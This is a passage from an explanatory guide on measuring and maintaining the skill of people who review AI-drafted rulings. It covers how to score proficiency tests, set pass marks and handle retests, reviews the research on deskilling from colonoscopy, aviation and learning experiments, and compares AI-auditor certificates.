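Firearms examiners compare marks on bullets and cartridge cases to decide whether the same gun fired them. They can answer that it did (an identification), that it did not (an elimination), or that they can't tell (inconclusive). *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reports on 51 of Houston's blind cases, which produced 570 decisions and no unsatisfactory results. But examiners answered "inconclusive" in 40.3% of the comparisons that had a definite right answer. The share was 31% when the same gun had fired the items and 74% when different guns had.

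Whether this is an excellent result or a poor one depends on the scoring.

| Treatment of inconclusive answers | Houston's firearms result |
|---|---|
| Count them as acceptable | No errors |
| Leave them out | All the definite answers were right |
| Count them as wrong | About 60% of answers were right |

Some people argue that inconclusive answers should be accepted because a damaged bullet may not carry enough marks to settle the question. An honest examiner should then say so, and marking her down for it would encourage guesses that could convict an innocent person. Neuman and colleagues expected some inconclusive answers because some of their evidence was in poor condition. But if inconclusive answers never count against anyone, an examiner can get a perfect score by never giving a definite answer. Leaving them out of the score is no better, since it rewards examiners who answer only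 the easy questions.

An inconclusive answer can also do harm. In Houston's tests, inconclusive answers were more than twice as common when different guns had fired the items as when the same gun had. A suspect whose gun did not fire the bullet would usually have received a report that failed to clear him.

A fairer method is to have independent experts decide in advance whether the evidence in each test case is good enough for a definite answer, and to count "inconclusive" as correct only when it isn't. The experts may be as cautious as the examiners, though, and difficulty is hard to judge in advance. In Houston, how often examiners answered "inconclusive" did not vary significantly with the difficulty the quality division had intended for a case.

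Output reviewers can also avoid making a decision, by referring the output to a specialist. Suppose Carla, another member of the example team, refers every output. If a referral counts as a catch, she has a catch rate of 100% and has never approved a flawed ruling, even though she has checked nothing. Even a reviewer who made referrals only as often as Houston's examiners were inconclusive would refer 80 of her 200 outputs a week. At ten minutes each, these would take her colleagues more than 13 hours.

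The team can prevent this by recording in the answer key whether a reviewer could settle each case from the file. If the reviewer could, referring a sound draft counts as a false alarm, and referring a flawed one counts as a catch only if she identifies the faulty passage. Carla would then fail on the sound cases. Referral is the right answer for questions that office rules send to a specialist, such as medical ones. The test should include a few of these and score them separately, because Ana also has to recognise a case she should not decide.

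### Choosing the length and the pass mark

The result of a short test depends heavily on luck. Suppose the team tests each reviewer on 20 flawed cases and requires 16 catches, or 80%. A reviewer who would catch 70% in the long run passes about 24% of the time, and one who would catch 80% fails about 37% of the time. A longer test makes some of these mistakes less common, as the table shows for a pass mark of 80%.

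| True catch rate | Passes with 20 flawed cases | Passes with 40 | Passes with 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 24% | 11% | 2% |
| 80% | 63% | 59% | 56% |
| 85% | 83% | 86% | 93% |
| 90% | 96% | 98% | Over 99% |
| Reading time, with as many sound cases | 7 hours | 13 hours | 33 hours |

No test of practical length can reliably judge a reviewer whose true catch rate is exactly at the pass mark. The team should therefore choose two rates and put the pass mark between them. It might decide, for example, that a reviewer who catches 70% of errors should usually fail and one who catches 85% should usually pass. It has to accept that reviewers between those rates could pass or fail.

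A test with 40 flawed cases would be a reasonable length for this team. The team has reserved 120 flawed cases for testing, enough for three such tests, each with five cases of every error type and a similar mix of difficulty. With 40 sound cases added, a test takes each reviewer about 13 hours, which should be spread over several days, and takes all 20 reviewers a total of 267 hours. A test with 100 flawed cases would take most of a working week per person and use up nearly all the reserved cases.

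These percentages are based on cases of equal difficulty. If each test has the same mix of easy and hard cases, luck will matter slightly less than the table suggests. If some tests are harder, the reviewers who take them will be at a disadvantage, as with the smear slides. The team can reduce this risk by using the trial readers' results to balance the tests, and by removing any case that turns out to be ambiguous and rescoring everyone.

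The 80% pass mark also needs a trial before the team fixes it. A case in the library counts as hard when fewer than half of its trial readers catch the error, so a test with many hard cases could fail nearly everyone. The team should first give the test to a few experienced people from outside the team whose work it trusts. If they average 75%, the pass mark is too high, and the team should lower it or use fewer hard cases. The score is also not an estimate of the live catch rate, because live work has a different mix of errors, including some that no reviewer on the team knows enough to catch.

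The sound cases need their own pass mark. Suppose a reviewer passes this part by wrongly flagging at most 4 of the 40. Ana, whose false-alarm rate is 5%, would pass 95% of the time, and Ben, whose rate is 15%, would pass 26% of the time. If the team wants people who flag as readily as Ben, it should allow more false alarms.

Requiring reviewers to pass both parts makes the test harder. A reviewer who catches 85% of errors and has Ana's false-alarm rate would pass both about 82% of the time. An automatic-failure rule like the one for smears would make the test far harder. If reviewers failed for missing any one of the five drafts that cite the wrong law, a reviewer who catches 90% of such errors would fail 41% of the time.

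### Deciding on retests

A second attempt protects good reviewers from bad luck but also gives weak ones another chance to pass by luck. England's lung cancer screening programme, which has had to balance the two, gives its radiologists an annual declared test called PERFECTS, modelled on PERFORMS. According to *Ensuring radiology reporting quality across a national lung cancer screening program* (Babar, Selby and colleagues, 2026), the organisers only watch how a mild outlier does on the next test, while a severe outlier may have to retake the test and discuss their performance with the radiologist in charge.

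The company that reads about 85% of the programme's scans also tracks how often each radiologist refers people for further review. If a radiologist reads 125 scans in three months and has a true referral rate of 5%, the observed rate will typically differ from that by about two percentage points by chance. The company therefore takes formal action only when a radiologist's rate exceeds the limit in two consecutive quarters. If chance alone would put a radiologist over the limit 5% of the time, it would do so twice in a row only 0.25% of the time.

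That calculation assumes the two quarters are independent, which may not be true. As Babar and colleagues acknowledge, a radiologist may exceed the limit because of where her patients live or how ill they are, and those causes can last from one quarter to the next. So the formal action begins with a review, in which an expert rereads the last 25 scans of the kind she refers too often. A review of 25 scans is still imprecise. If the expert agrees with 80% of her decisions, the true rate of agreement could be about 18 percentage points higher or lower.

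The simplest retest rule for the example team's declared test is to let a reviewer pass if she reaches the mark on either of two attempts. Another rule is to add the scores, so that a reviewer who fails the first test needs 64 catches out of 80 over both. The table gives the chance of passing the flawed cases in a 40-case test under each rule, assuming the reviewer's skill does not change between attempts.

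| True catch rate | One attempt | Best of two attempts | Both attempts added together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 11% | 21% | 12% |
| 80% | 59% | 83% | 70% |
| 85% | 86% | 98% | 95% |

Adding the scores works better here because it passes most of the good reviewers who were unlucky the first time and hardly helps those with a true rate of 70%. If all 20 reviewers had a true rate of 85%, about three would fail the first attempt, but only one would still fail after the second. The team should apply the same method to false alarms, allowing a total of eight across the 80 sound cases.

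It would be unfair to add the scores if the reviewer had trained in between, because her old mistakes would count against her new skill. The rule could therefore have two stages:

1. A reviewer who fails takes a second test within a few weeks, without extra training, and the team adds the scores.
2. If she still fails, she works on her weak points in practice sessions and then takes a third test, which counts by itself.

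Until a reviewer passes, a colleague should also read the outputs she checks, to protect claimants while she improves. After the third test, the manager should look at all the evidence about her work. Attempts should be limited because a reviewer with a true rate of 70% who took the 20-case test three times would have a 56% chance of passing at least once.

Three tests use up all the reserved cases, and reviewers who have taken a test will talk about it, so everyone should take the same test in the same week. Replacing all 120 flawed cases and the 120 sound cases paired with them would take about 240 hours of expert checking, so the team should test people only as often as it needs to. Passing shows only how someone performed on that test, and an employer will want to know more before issuing a certificate.

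### Using both kinds of test

The planted cases used to measure the live catch rate also serve as blind tests. Each reviewer gets too few of them to be judged fairly as an individual, so decisions about who needs more training should be based on the declared test. The blind results can show whether the team as a whole works as well on an ordinary day as it does in the declared test.

To compare open and blind tests, the team should choose the cases for both at random from the same pool, so that neither set is harder. It should also ask reviewers to report any planted case they recognise, before they see the answer, and count those results separately, because those reviewers knew they were being tested.

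An AI checker can take the declared test too. *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* tested an AI on 600 cases from ten PERFORMS sets, which allowed a comparison with the people who had taken the same tests. The example team could test an AI checker this way before letting it read the team's live work, as long as the AI's supplier doesn't keep the cases.

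Suppose the 20 reviewers catch 85% of the errors in their declared test and 75% of those in 400 blind cases. The ten-point gap has a margin of error of about five points, so it is unlikely to be luck. Because the reviewers can find these errors when they know they are being scored, the manager should focus on their workload and how they check live drafts more than on further lessons. If they caught only 70% in both tests, they would need more practice.

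## Keeping skill when AI handles most cases

A reviewer who passes a proficiency test this year may not pass it three years from now. Before her office had an AI, Ana decided every claim from the file and wrote the ruling herself. Now she reads 200 AI drafts a week and rarely has to decide a claim from scratch. If her judgment fades from lack of use, she may stop noticing when a draft is wrong.

### Losing a skill, never gaining it and learning it wrong

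*Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, following Berzin and Topol, separates three problems that people often group together as deskilling. *Deskilling* in the strict sense is the loss of an ability that someone already had. *Never-skilling* happens when a newcomer fails to develop an ability because the AI does the work that would have taught it. *Mis-skilling* is learning the AI's errors as if they were correct.

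In *Is AI ruining our skills?*, Lenharo (2026) describes accountants who had relied on an automated (non-AI) system for more than a decade. When they lost the system, they found they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. An office can accept this kind of loss if its software hardly ever fails and nobody needs the old skill for anything else. For example, a benefits office can let its referees forget how to lay out a ruling, but if they need to know how to decide a case in order to check the AI, it can't let them lose that skill.

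Mis-skilling needs a different remedy from the other two. Suppose the drafting tool regularly ignores cuts in a claimant's hours. After a year of reading its drafts, a referee may come to believe that the cuts don't matter. She needs feedback from an answer key written from the law, because she would repeat the mistake if she only practised deciding claims without the AI. The evidence for lasting mis-skilling is thin, although the medical students who had practised with the same AI tended to make the same mistakes.

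### Whether checking depends on being able to do the task

When an AI marks a spot on a medical image, a doctor can check it by looking at the spot. Sánchez (2026) suggests in *Augmentation or erosion?* that checking a full diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. Checking a draft ruling is more like checking a diagnosis than checking a marked spot. Sánchez's review also describes a trial in which 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76% and those without it 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians with access may have gained little because they could not tell when the model was right, but the trial did not test this.

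Sánchez also reports an experiment with 27 radiologists that suggests skill at the task helps with checking. They rated mammograms after seeing suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, readers at every level of experience gave the correct rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right 20% of the time and the most experienced 46%. Experience brings more than the ability to read images unaided, so that ability may not explain the whole difference. The share of wrong suggestions, 12 of 40, was also far higher than a hospital would tolerate. Still, skill at the task is not enough, because even the most experienced readers gave the wrong rating in more than half of the cases where the suggestion was wrong.

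How much Ana needs this skill probably depends on the type of error. She can catch a wrong name, an invented fact, a contradiction or evidence from the wrong period by checking that the draft is consistent or by comparing it with the file. To notice a missing fact, the wrong law, a misapplied rule or a conclusion that doesn't follow, she needs some idea of what the right ruling would be. If she is losing the ability to decide claims, her catch rate should fall first for those four types. The team can watch for this by reporting catch rates for the two groups separately.

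### The evidence from colonoscopy

The most direct evidence on deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the large bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. An AI can mark suspected growths on the screen. A doctor's *adenoma detection rate* is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

Four Polish centres introduced AI for colonoscopy at the end of 2021 and used it on some days but not others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648. The true fall could be between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies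 before the study.

The patients differed between the two periods, but the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. The change in workload is a more serious problem. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, counting those with AI. Doctors in a hurry would find fewer adenomas, and the study has no record of how long they looked. The detection rate was only 25.3% even on days with AI. That could mean the doctors had become less able or less attentive in general, or that something other than AI had changed.

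Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the paper doesn't make clear how all the patients came to be in the later group. The fall was also largest in the two centres that started with the highest rates, as one would expect if luck had raised those rates. The researchers themselves mention this possibility.

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) found no such decline at one Japanese centre between 2021 and 2023. The centre installed AI in half of its examination rooms, and the researchers compared 4,712 examinations, half with AI and half without. Doctors with detection rates of at least 25% before the centre installed AI maintained a higher rate when working without it. Those who started lower showed no significant change. But the study had no group that never used AI, and doctors may improve over three years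 anyway, which could hide some loss of skill.

Two British doctors, Henry and East (2026), pointed out a less reassuring pattern in the same data in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*. Doctors had found invasive cancer in 1.8% of the examinations without AI and 0.7% of those with it. Henry and East suggested that AI draws doctors' attention to trivial growths at the expense of dangerous ones. In *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura's team answered that there were only 47 cancers in all, and that these were too large for AI to help much in finding them. They thought the patients had probably differed in unmeasured ways. That is plausible, but such differences could also have affected the reassuring result. For the example team, the lesson is to count serious errors separately, since reviewers could keep up their total number of flags by finding more trivial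 faults.

A newer Norwegian trial followed doctors before they had AI, while they used it and after they lost access to it. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) analysed 5,013 examinations by 13 doctors and counted those in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
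|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's results changed reliably between the first and last periods. But the experienced doctors' result is also consistent with a true fall to about 23%, so the trial doesn't rule out a loss nearly as large as the Polish one. Some of the inexperienced doctors did fewer than 30 examinations in the last period.

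Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any decline may be temporary. When the Polish doctors' detection fell, they were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. This doesn't explain why the Japanese doctors, who also kept using AI, showed no decline. Sánchez's review, published in October 2026, identified only the Polish study as direct evidence, although the Japanese and Norwegian studies had appeared before its last search in August. The three studies suggest that deskilling is possible but don't establish it, and none measured how well doctors checked AI output for mistakes.

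### Lost skill or lost effort

Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who are used to AI become less motivated and focused without it. That would be a loss of effort, which can happen much faster than a loss of skill. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three online experiments with 1,222 people. In one, participants worked on 11 fraction problems with or without an AI assistant, then everyone worked on three more without AI. Those who had used the assistant solved 71% of the last three, compared with 77% for the others. In a reading comprehension experiment, the figures were 76% and 89%.

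Fifteen minutes is too short a time to forget fractions, so the AI users may have tried less hard or missed the practice that the others got from the earlier problems. Those who said they mainly asked the AI for answers scored 65%, while those who asked for hints or explanations scored 76%. This comparison is weaker because people chose how to use the AI. Participants were not paid for correct answers and were not tested again later.

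Other short experiments have produced conflicting results. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had requested AI help with logic puzzles did worse once they no longer had it. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports no harm after AI access ended, and some benefit for less educated participants. But its follow-up questions were about the task participants had just completed, so they could answer well without solving a new problem.

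One longer experiment comes closer to a reviewer's work. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025), 67 people judged whether news items were real or fake over four weeks. They discussed some items with an AI and then judged new ones alone. By the last week, their performance on the new items was 15.3% lower than at the start. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) notes that their accuracy before each AI session had not reliably changed, and that no comparison group did the same task for four weeks without AI. The decline in performance after AI sessions might therefore reflect tiredness or reliance on the AI instead of lost ability.

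The example team can separate the two causes by having reviewers decide some claims before they see the draft. If those decisions stay accurate while the catch rate on planted errors falls, the reviewers still have the skill but aren't using it on the drafts. If accuracy and the catch rate both fall, they need practice.

### What older research and aviation add

In 1998 Winfred Arthur and colleagues combined the results of 53 articles on skill loss. After more than a year without practice, performance had fallen by about 1.4 standard deviations, which put the average person below about 92% of people who had just finished training. Mental skills decayed more than physical ones. Ana still works with claims every day, so she should lose much less skill, except in tasks the AI has taken over completely.

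Pilots are a closer comparison because they still fly while automation does much of the work. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises the results as showing that the pilots' hand skills were largely intact, but that they had become worse at keeping track of the situation, diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next. A reviewer's job depends almost entirely on such mental skills.

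America's aviation regulator has encouraged airlines since 2013 to let pilots fly by hand when conditions are suitable. Hand flying mainly exercises the skills that Casner's pilots had kept, unless pilots also navigate and diagnose faults themselves. Similarly, in a benefits office, Ana gets a lot of useful practice from deciding a claim, even if she never writes it up, but little from typing out a ruling if someone has already told her the answer.

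### A maintenance schedule

Yuichi Mori, who worked on the Polish and Norwegian studies, told Lenharo that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now". The schedule below is therefore a guess, so the team should start with the parts that have other benefits.

**Deciding before seeing the draft.** Each week, the software hides the draft in four of Ana's cases until she has recorded her decision, the rule it depends on and the main facts. The software should choose the cases, because Ana might choose easy ones. If deciding first adds 15 minutes per case, it takes her an hour a week and the whole team 1,000 hours over a 50-week year. A colleague settles any disagreement between Ana and the draft. If reviewers disagree with one draft in ten, settling these cases adds about 67 hours a year.

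Deciding first is the best-supported part, though the evidence is only indirect. It gives Ana practice in the mental skill that the pilots lost, and the draft can't influence a decision she has already made. But it would be a slow way to catch errors in the current week's work. Even if it raised the catch rate on those 80 outputs from 70% to 90%, the team would spend about 60 hours for each extra error caught. Choosing the riskiest outputs, with an error rate of 8%, would reduce this to about 16 hours.

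Once a month, Ana could write a complete ruling without AI. If that takes two hours instead of a ten-minute review, it adds 22 hours a year for her and 440 for the team. The Polish study gives little reason to expect this to do much to preserve their skill. The doctors did nearly half of the later examinations (648 of 1,382) without AI, and their unaided detection rate still fell. The monthly rulings would prepare the office for a breakdown of the system, so an office that could wait for repairs should leave them out. Working without AI adds much less time in radiology. At Northwestern, a report without an AI draft took about 30 seconds longer, so a day of 100 such reports would take less than an hour longer.

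American doctors who interpret mammograms must read at least 960 in two years, and Britain's screening programme has long expected 5,000 a year. These rules exclude people who read only occasionally, but they don't ensure that readers see many cancers. At five cancers per 1,000 women, 960 mammograms include only about five. Ana reads 10,000 outputs a year and would easily meet either minimum, yet she rarely decides a claim unaided. A volume rule is more useful for a manager who reviews 20 outputs a week and sees about 20 serious errors a year. The team should give such part-time reviewers as many known-answer cases as everyone else.

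American pilots can carry passengers only if they have made three take-offs and landings in the past 90 days. The team could have a similar recency rule, requiring a refresher from anyone who has not reviewed for three months. The three-month threshold comes from the pilots' rule because nobody has measured how fast reviewers' skills decline during a break.

Every three months, each reviewer works through 12 new refresher cases, half of them flawed, with feedback after each. Quarterly practice avoids the long gap that a single annual course would leave. The cases should concentrate on errors that are rare in live work and on mistakes that the current AI often makes, which is also the best protection against mis-skilling. At 12 minutes a case, the practice takes the team 192 hours a year, and experts would need another 48 hours to check the 48 new cases.

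Giving reviewers feedback on how they use the AI may also help. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), learners who received this feedback later scored close to those who had never had AI help. Ana could get a monthly note showing how often she opened the sources before approving a draft.

**Triggers for retraining.** Some events should lead to extra training without waiting for the next refresher.

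| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| A reviewer returns after three months away | She completes a refresher before approving outputs alone |
| The law or the AI model changes | Everyone gets a short lesson and new practice cases |
| The team's catch rate on planted errors falls by more than 6 points between quarters | The manager checks whether decisions made before seeing the draft have also become less accurate |
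| A reviewer makes one of the AI's known mistakes in her own decision | She practises on that rule with a verified answer key |
| A reviewer's results are unusually poor for two quarters in a row | She takes a declared test |

The team checks about 520 planted errors a quarter, so its catch rate would rarely differ by more than 6 percentage points between two quarters by chance alone. One reviewer checks only 26, too few to justify retraining her after a single bad quarter.

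The whole schedule takes this much time in a year:

| Part | Hours for the team |
|---|---|
| Deciding four cases a week before seeing the draft | 1,000 |
| Settling disagreements | 67 |
| One ruling a month without AI | 440 |
| Quarterly refreshers | 192 |
| Checking new refresher cases | 48 |
| Total | 1,747 |

The schedule's hours equal about 5% of the 33,000 hours the team spends reviewing. The practice course takes about eight hours for each extra error caught. To match that rate, the schedule would have to prevent about 220 misses a year, which means keeping the catch rate five or six percentage points higher than it would otherwise be. Without the monthly rulings, about four points would be enough.

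A one-fifth fall, like the one in the Polish detection rate, would take the team's catch rate from 70% to about 55%. Preventing less than half of that fall would be enough to justify the schedule. If reviewers lose nothing, as the Japanese and Norwegian results suggest, the time is mostly wasted. The team could therefore start the schedule with ten reviewers and compare both groups' catch rates before and after a year.

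### What newcomers should do by hand

Newcomers have no earlier skill to maintain. Simar Bajaj, a medical student and journalist, and the surgeon Joseph Sakran argue that doctors who never learned to reason may not be able to learn it later, whereas those who forgot may relearn it, according to 凤凰网's *专家警示医学生过度依赖AI* (2026). They want trainees to regularly work through some cases without AI.

An experiment at the AI company Anthropic supports their concern. Lenharo reports that 52 software engineers completed a basic coding task, half of them with an AI assistant, and then took a quiz on what they had learned. The AI group scored 50% and the others 67%. The AI group did particularly badly on questions about diagnosing errors in code, which reviewers have to do.

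Using AI in training is not always harmful. The medical students who practised with it on lung scans did better afterwards, when working without it. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) also reports better later results in a study of six endoscopists. Trattner describes a school mathematics experiment in which unrestricted AI help lowered students' later scores, while an AI tutor designed to guide them largely avoided this harm. A newcomer can safely use AI to explain a rule or mark her attempt, but she should attempt the case first.

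*Flight rules for clinical AI* suggests restricting trainees' access to AI until they have basic clinical competence. Research on trainee endoscopists shows that this competence is hard to define as a number of cases. In studies that Pedersen and colleagues cite, detection improved after about 140 supervised examinations, but trainees needed 325 examinations of men and 539 of women to reach an adequate detection rate. An office should therefore set a minimum period and let newcomers move on only when they pass a test.

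For the example team, a newcomer's first six months could look like this:

| Weeks | Work | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Decides closed claims and writes the rulings without AI | 60 rulings |
| 5–12 | Decides each live claim before opening the AI's draft | 80 claims a week |
| 13–24 | Reviews drafts normally and takes the practice course | 30 practice cases a week |

The closed claims should include common disputes and the rules that reviewers most often misapply. The trainee should write complete rulings at this stage to learn which facts a ruling needs. Otherwise, she won't notice when a draft leaves one out. An experienced referee goes through each ruling with her, including the correct ones, in case she got the right answer for the wrong reason.

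Before seeing any AI drafts, the trainee decides 40 closed claims that are new to her and has to get both the result and the governing rule right in at least 34. Someone who is right 90% of the time would pass about nine times in ten, and someone who is right 80% of the time would pass about three times in ten. If she fails, she keeps working by hand. Someone who already knows the law well could take the test on the first day and skip most of the first stage.

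Over the first 12 weeks, the newcomer reviews about 1,760 fewer outputs than an experienced colleague, or about 290 hours of reviewing. Managers will be tempted to save this time, since someone who approves good AI drafts can look competent from the start. When people advance without being able to work independently of AI, *AI In Dental Education* attributes the failure to the training programme, not the student. The unaided test shows the manager whether the newcomer can work without AI before she signs her first ruling.

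## What existing AI-auditor credentials certify

Training a newcomer takes six months, so an office that needs reviewers sooner may look for applicants who already hold a certificate in AI auditing, which several organisations sell. Almost all of these certificates are for AI-system auditors, but the office needs people who can judge individual rulings. Job titles won't help it tell the two apart because, according to the digital skills framework SFIA, titles such as "AI auditor" don't define what someone is accountable for. techUK's *Mapping the Responsible AI Profession* (2025) concludes that organisations have little guidance on which credentials indicate real expertise.

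### ISACA's Advanced in AI Audit

ISACA, an association for people who audit and secure computer systems, launched Advanced in AI Audit (AAIA) in 2025 for people who already know how to audit. According to ISACA's *How to get AAIA certified*, anyone who holds the association's main auditing certificate, the CISA, can apply. Certified internal auditors and several kinds of accountant can also apply if their job involves auditing or advising on information technology.

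The AAIA exam has 90 multiple-choice questions and lasts 150 minutes, or 100 seconds per question. Candidates choose the best of four options and can't bring notes. Governance and risk make up 33% of the exam, AI operations 46%, and auditing tools and techniques 21%. ISACA's *What is covered on the AAIA exam?* divides AI operations into seven topics, including supervision of an AI system's outputs, impacts and decisions. If the seven topics had equal weight, about six questions would cover supervision.

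ISACA also lists 23 tasks that a holder should be able to do. Twenty-one of them begin with "evaluate", usually followed by a policy, a programme or a control. Only one task mentions an AI system's outputs, as part of assessing the system's whole life cycle.

ISACA intends its questions to measure practical knowledge, and a question could well show a faulty output and ask what is wrong with it. But the candidate would then know there was a problem to find and have four possible answers to choose from, whereas a reviewer has to notice the problem unprompted. A reviewer can also look up the statute while working, so a closed-book exam tests memory more than the habit of checking.

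The pass mark is 450 on a scale from 200 to 800, which ISACA describes as the "minimum standard of knowledge". A candidate who fails can try again up to three times within 12 months, after waits of 30, 90 and 90 days. Someone with a 30% chance of passing each time would have a 76% chance of passing at least once in four attempts. Each attempt costs $459 for members and $599 for others, and the certificate costs another $50. Candidates see how they did in each of the three areas but not which questions they got wrong.

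To keep the certificate, holders must do ten hours of AI study a year and keep their original audit qualification active. By comparison, the example team's practice course takes 72 hours. ISACA doesn't allow holders to retake the exam while they are certified.

An employer should also know whether anyone has checked the certifier. ISACA's candidate guide lists four of its older certificates, including the CISA, as accredited under ISO/IEC 17024, the international standard for organisations that certify people, but not AAIA. The AAIA exam may still be good, but the CISA's accreditation doesn't extend to it.

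Maundrill (2026) reports in *AI Training Critical as Governance Challenges Grow* that, besides AAIA, ISACA offers certificates in AI security management and AI risk, and plans to launch one in AI governance in early 2027.

### Governance certificates and lead-auditor courses

The IAPP, an association that started with privacy professionals, offers a certificate called Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional (AIGP). Its exam has 100 multiple-choice questions on how AI works, the laws that apply to it, and how to manage its development and use. Candidates need no earlier qualification, and holders renew every two years with 20 credits of further education. The AIGP is for people who run an organisation's AI governance, so it isn't strictly an auditing credential, though employers will see it on auditors' CVs.

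In September 2026 IAPP also published Casovan's *AI Governance Skills Framework*, which describes the jobs in this field. IAPP drew on its own surveys from 2023 to 2026 and on public job profiles collected between January and July 2026. It sorted the work into eight types: policy, governance, technical, product, ethics, risk, legal and assurance. None of these is named for checking individual outputs, possibly because IAPP collected only profiles that explicitly called for AI governance work, which an advertisement for a radiologist or a benefits referee would seldom do. The framework is not yet linked to any course or exam, so nobody can hold it as a qualification.

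Other applicants will have taken a lead-auditor course for ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for how an organisation manages its AI. The standard requires, among other things, an AI policy, people responsible for carrying it out, and a way of assessing risks. Training companies sell the courses, which typically last five days and teach participants how to lead an audit against the standard. Participants usually practise on an invented company and then take a written exam. Providers often give a provisional title to people who have passed the exam but lack experience, and keep "lead auditor" for those who have it, so an employer should read the exact title and ask how many audits the applicant has led.

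ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets rules for the companies that audit organisations against ISO/IEC 42001 and issue the certificates. Each company must decide what its auditors need to know about AI and make sure that every audit team has that knowledge between its members. ISO/IEC 42006 builds on ISO/IEC 17021-1, a general standard for companies that certify management systems, which requires a competent evaluator to watch a new auditor conduct an audit. This tests practical skill in interviewing staff, sampling records and weighing evidence, all of which an auditor could do well without ever reading a draft ruling. The rules apply to the company, so an individual applicant can't be "certified to ISO/IEC 42006".

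### BABL AI and ForHumanity

BABL AI, an American company that audits algorithms, trains auditors through five courses that anyone can take: AI and machine learning, risk assessment, governance, the statistics of testing, and auditing. According to BABL AI's *AI & Algorithm Auditor Certificate Program Handbook* (2024), students who score at least 70% on the quizzes receive a certificate of completion for each course, and those who complete all five receive a "professional certificate". To be fully certified, candidates must also score 70% on a final project, sign a code of ethics and pass an exam supervised over Zoom. The exam has about 40 multiple-choice and short-answer questions based on case studies. Holders renew their certification every year by taking a short refresher exam, further education or both.

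An applicant's CV may not show which of the three credentials she has. The first two require only lectures and quizzes, so they differ greatly from the third.

The handbook's sample case concerns an algorithm that ranks job applicants. It turns each résumé and job description into a long list of numbers and calculates how similar the lists are. The certification candidate reads how the system works and what data it uses. An output reviewer, by contrast, would have one applicant's résumé and have to decide whether the algorithm had ranked that applicant wrongly.

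BABL AI says its training does not prepare people to audit without supervision by someone more experienced. The certificate would therefore suit a junior member of an audit team better than a referee who approves rulings alone.

ForHumanity, a non-profit that writes criteria for auditing AI systems, calls its ForHumanity Certified Auditor (FHCA) title the "gold standard". Candidates earn it by passing a series of exams, and all candidates must take ForHumanity's *Foundations of Independent Audit of AI Systems (IAAIS)*, which teaches the organisation's own terms, roles and audit manuals. The title is therefore most useful to someone who will audit against ForHumanity's criteria. The FHCA and BABL AI's certificate are also less independent of each other than they look on a CV. BABL AI's candidates sign ForHumanity's code of ethics, and BABL AI's *AI and Algorithm Certificate Program* says that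 the company's founder, Shea Brown, sits on ForHumanity's board.

| Credential | What the holder assesses | Entry requirement | Assessment | Practical test | Renewal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISACA's AAIA | AI systems and the organisation's controls over them | CISA, or another audit or accounting qualification and a relevant job | 90 multiple-choice questions | None | Ten hours of AI study a year |
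| IAPP's AIGP | An organisation's governance of AI | None | 100 multiple-choice questions | None | 20 credits every two years |
| ISO/IEC 42001 lead auditor | An organisation's AI management system | Varies; the full title usually needs audit experience | Written exam | Class exercises | Set by the provider |
| BABL AI's certification | Algorithms and how an organisation governs them | None for the courses | Quizzes, project and an exam of about 40 questions | Final project | Refresher exam or study each year |
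| ForHumanity's FHCA | AI systems, against ForHumanity's criteria | Foundations course | Series of exams | None described | Check with ForHumanity |

Auditors in other fields sometimes have to show more experience. To become a lead auditor of labour conditions and ethics under RBA's *Auditor Training Requirements*, a person must complete at least 35 days of such audits, a two-hour short-answer test and a 45-minute telephone interview.

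### Whether candidates have to find errors

None of the issuers in the table appears to score candidates on how many errors they find in a set of real AI outputs, or to record their false alarms. AAIA's closest equivalent is its questions on supervision.

BABL AI's final project is the most practical of the five assessments. It combines exercises in risk assessment, governance, bias testing and auditing, and a staff member reviews the result. BABL AI describes the project and exam as tests of "real-world audit judgment", which fairly describes the exercises. Bias testing uses a system's outputs in bulk, so a candidate might compare how often the system rejects men and women without checking whether any individual decision was right.

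The closest training is the Institute of Internal Auditors' *AI-Enabled Internal Audit Certificate Program*, which is for auditors who use AI in their own work. In its practical sessions and final projects, participants use tools such as ChatGPT on made-up data. The program teaches "output validation" and professional scepticism, so participants practise something like output review. An employer could ask a certificate holder whether her project contained planted errors, how many she found, and how many sound statements she wrongly questioned. If she doesn't know, the certificate shows that she has practised checking but not how well she does it.

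### The standard for correcting machine translation

The closest thing to a standard for people who check AI outputs is ISO 18587, a translation standard published in 2017. It covers *post-editing*, in which a person corrects a machine translation until it is as good as a human translator's. The post-editor has to check fluent text that may be wrong against its source.

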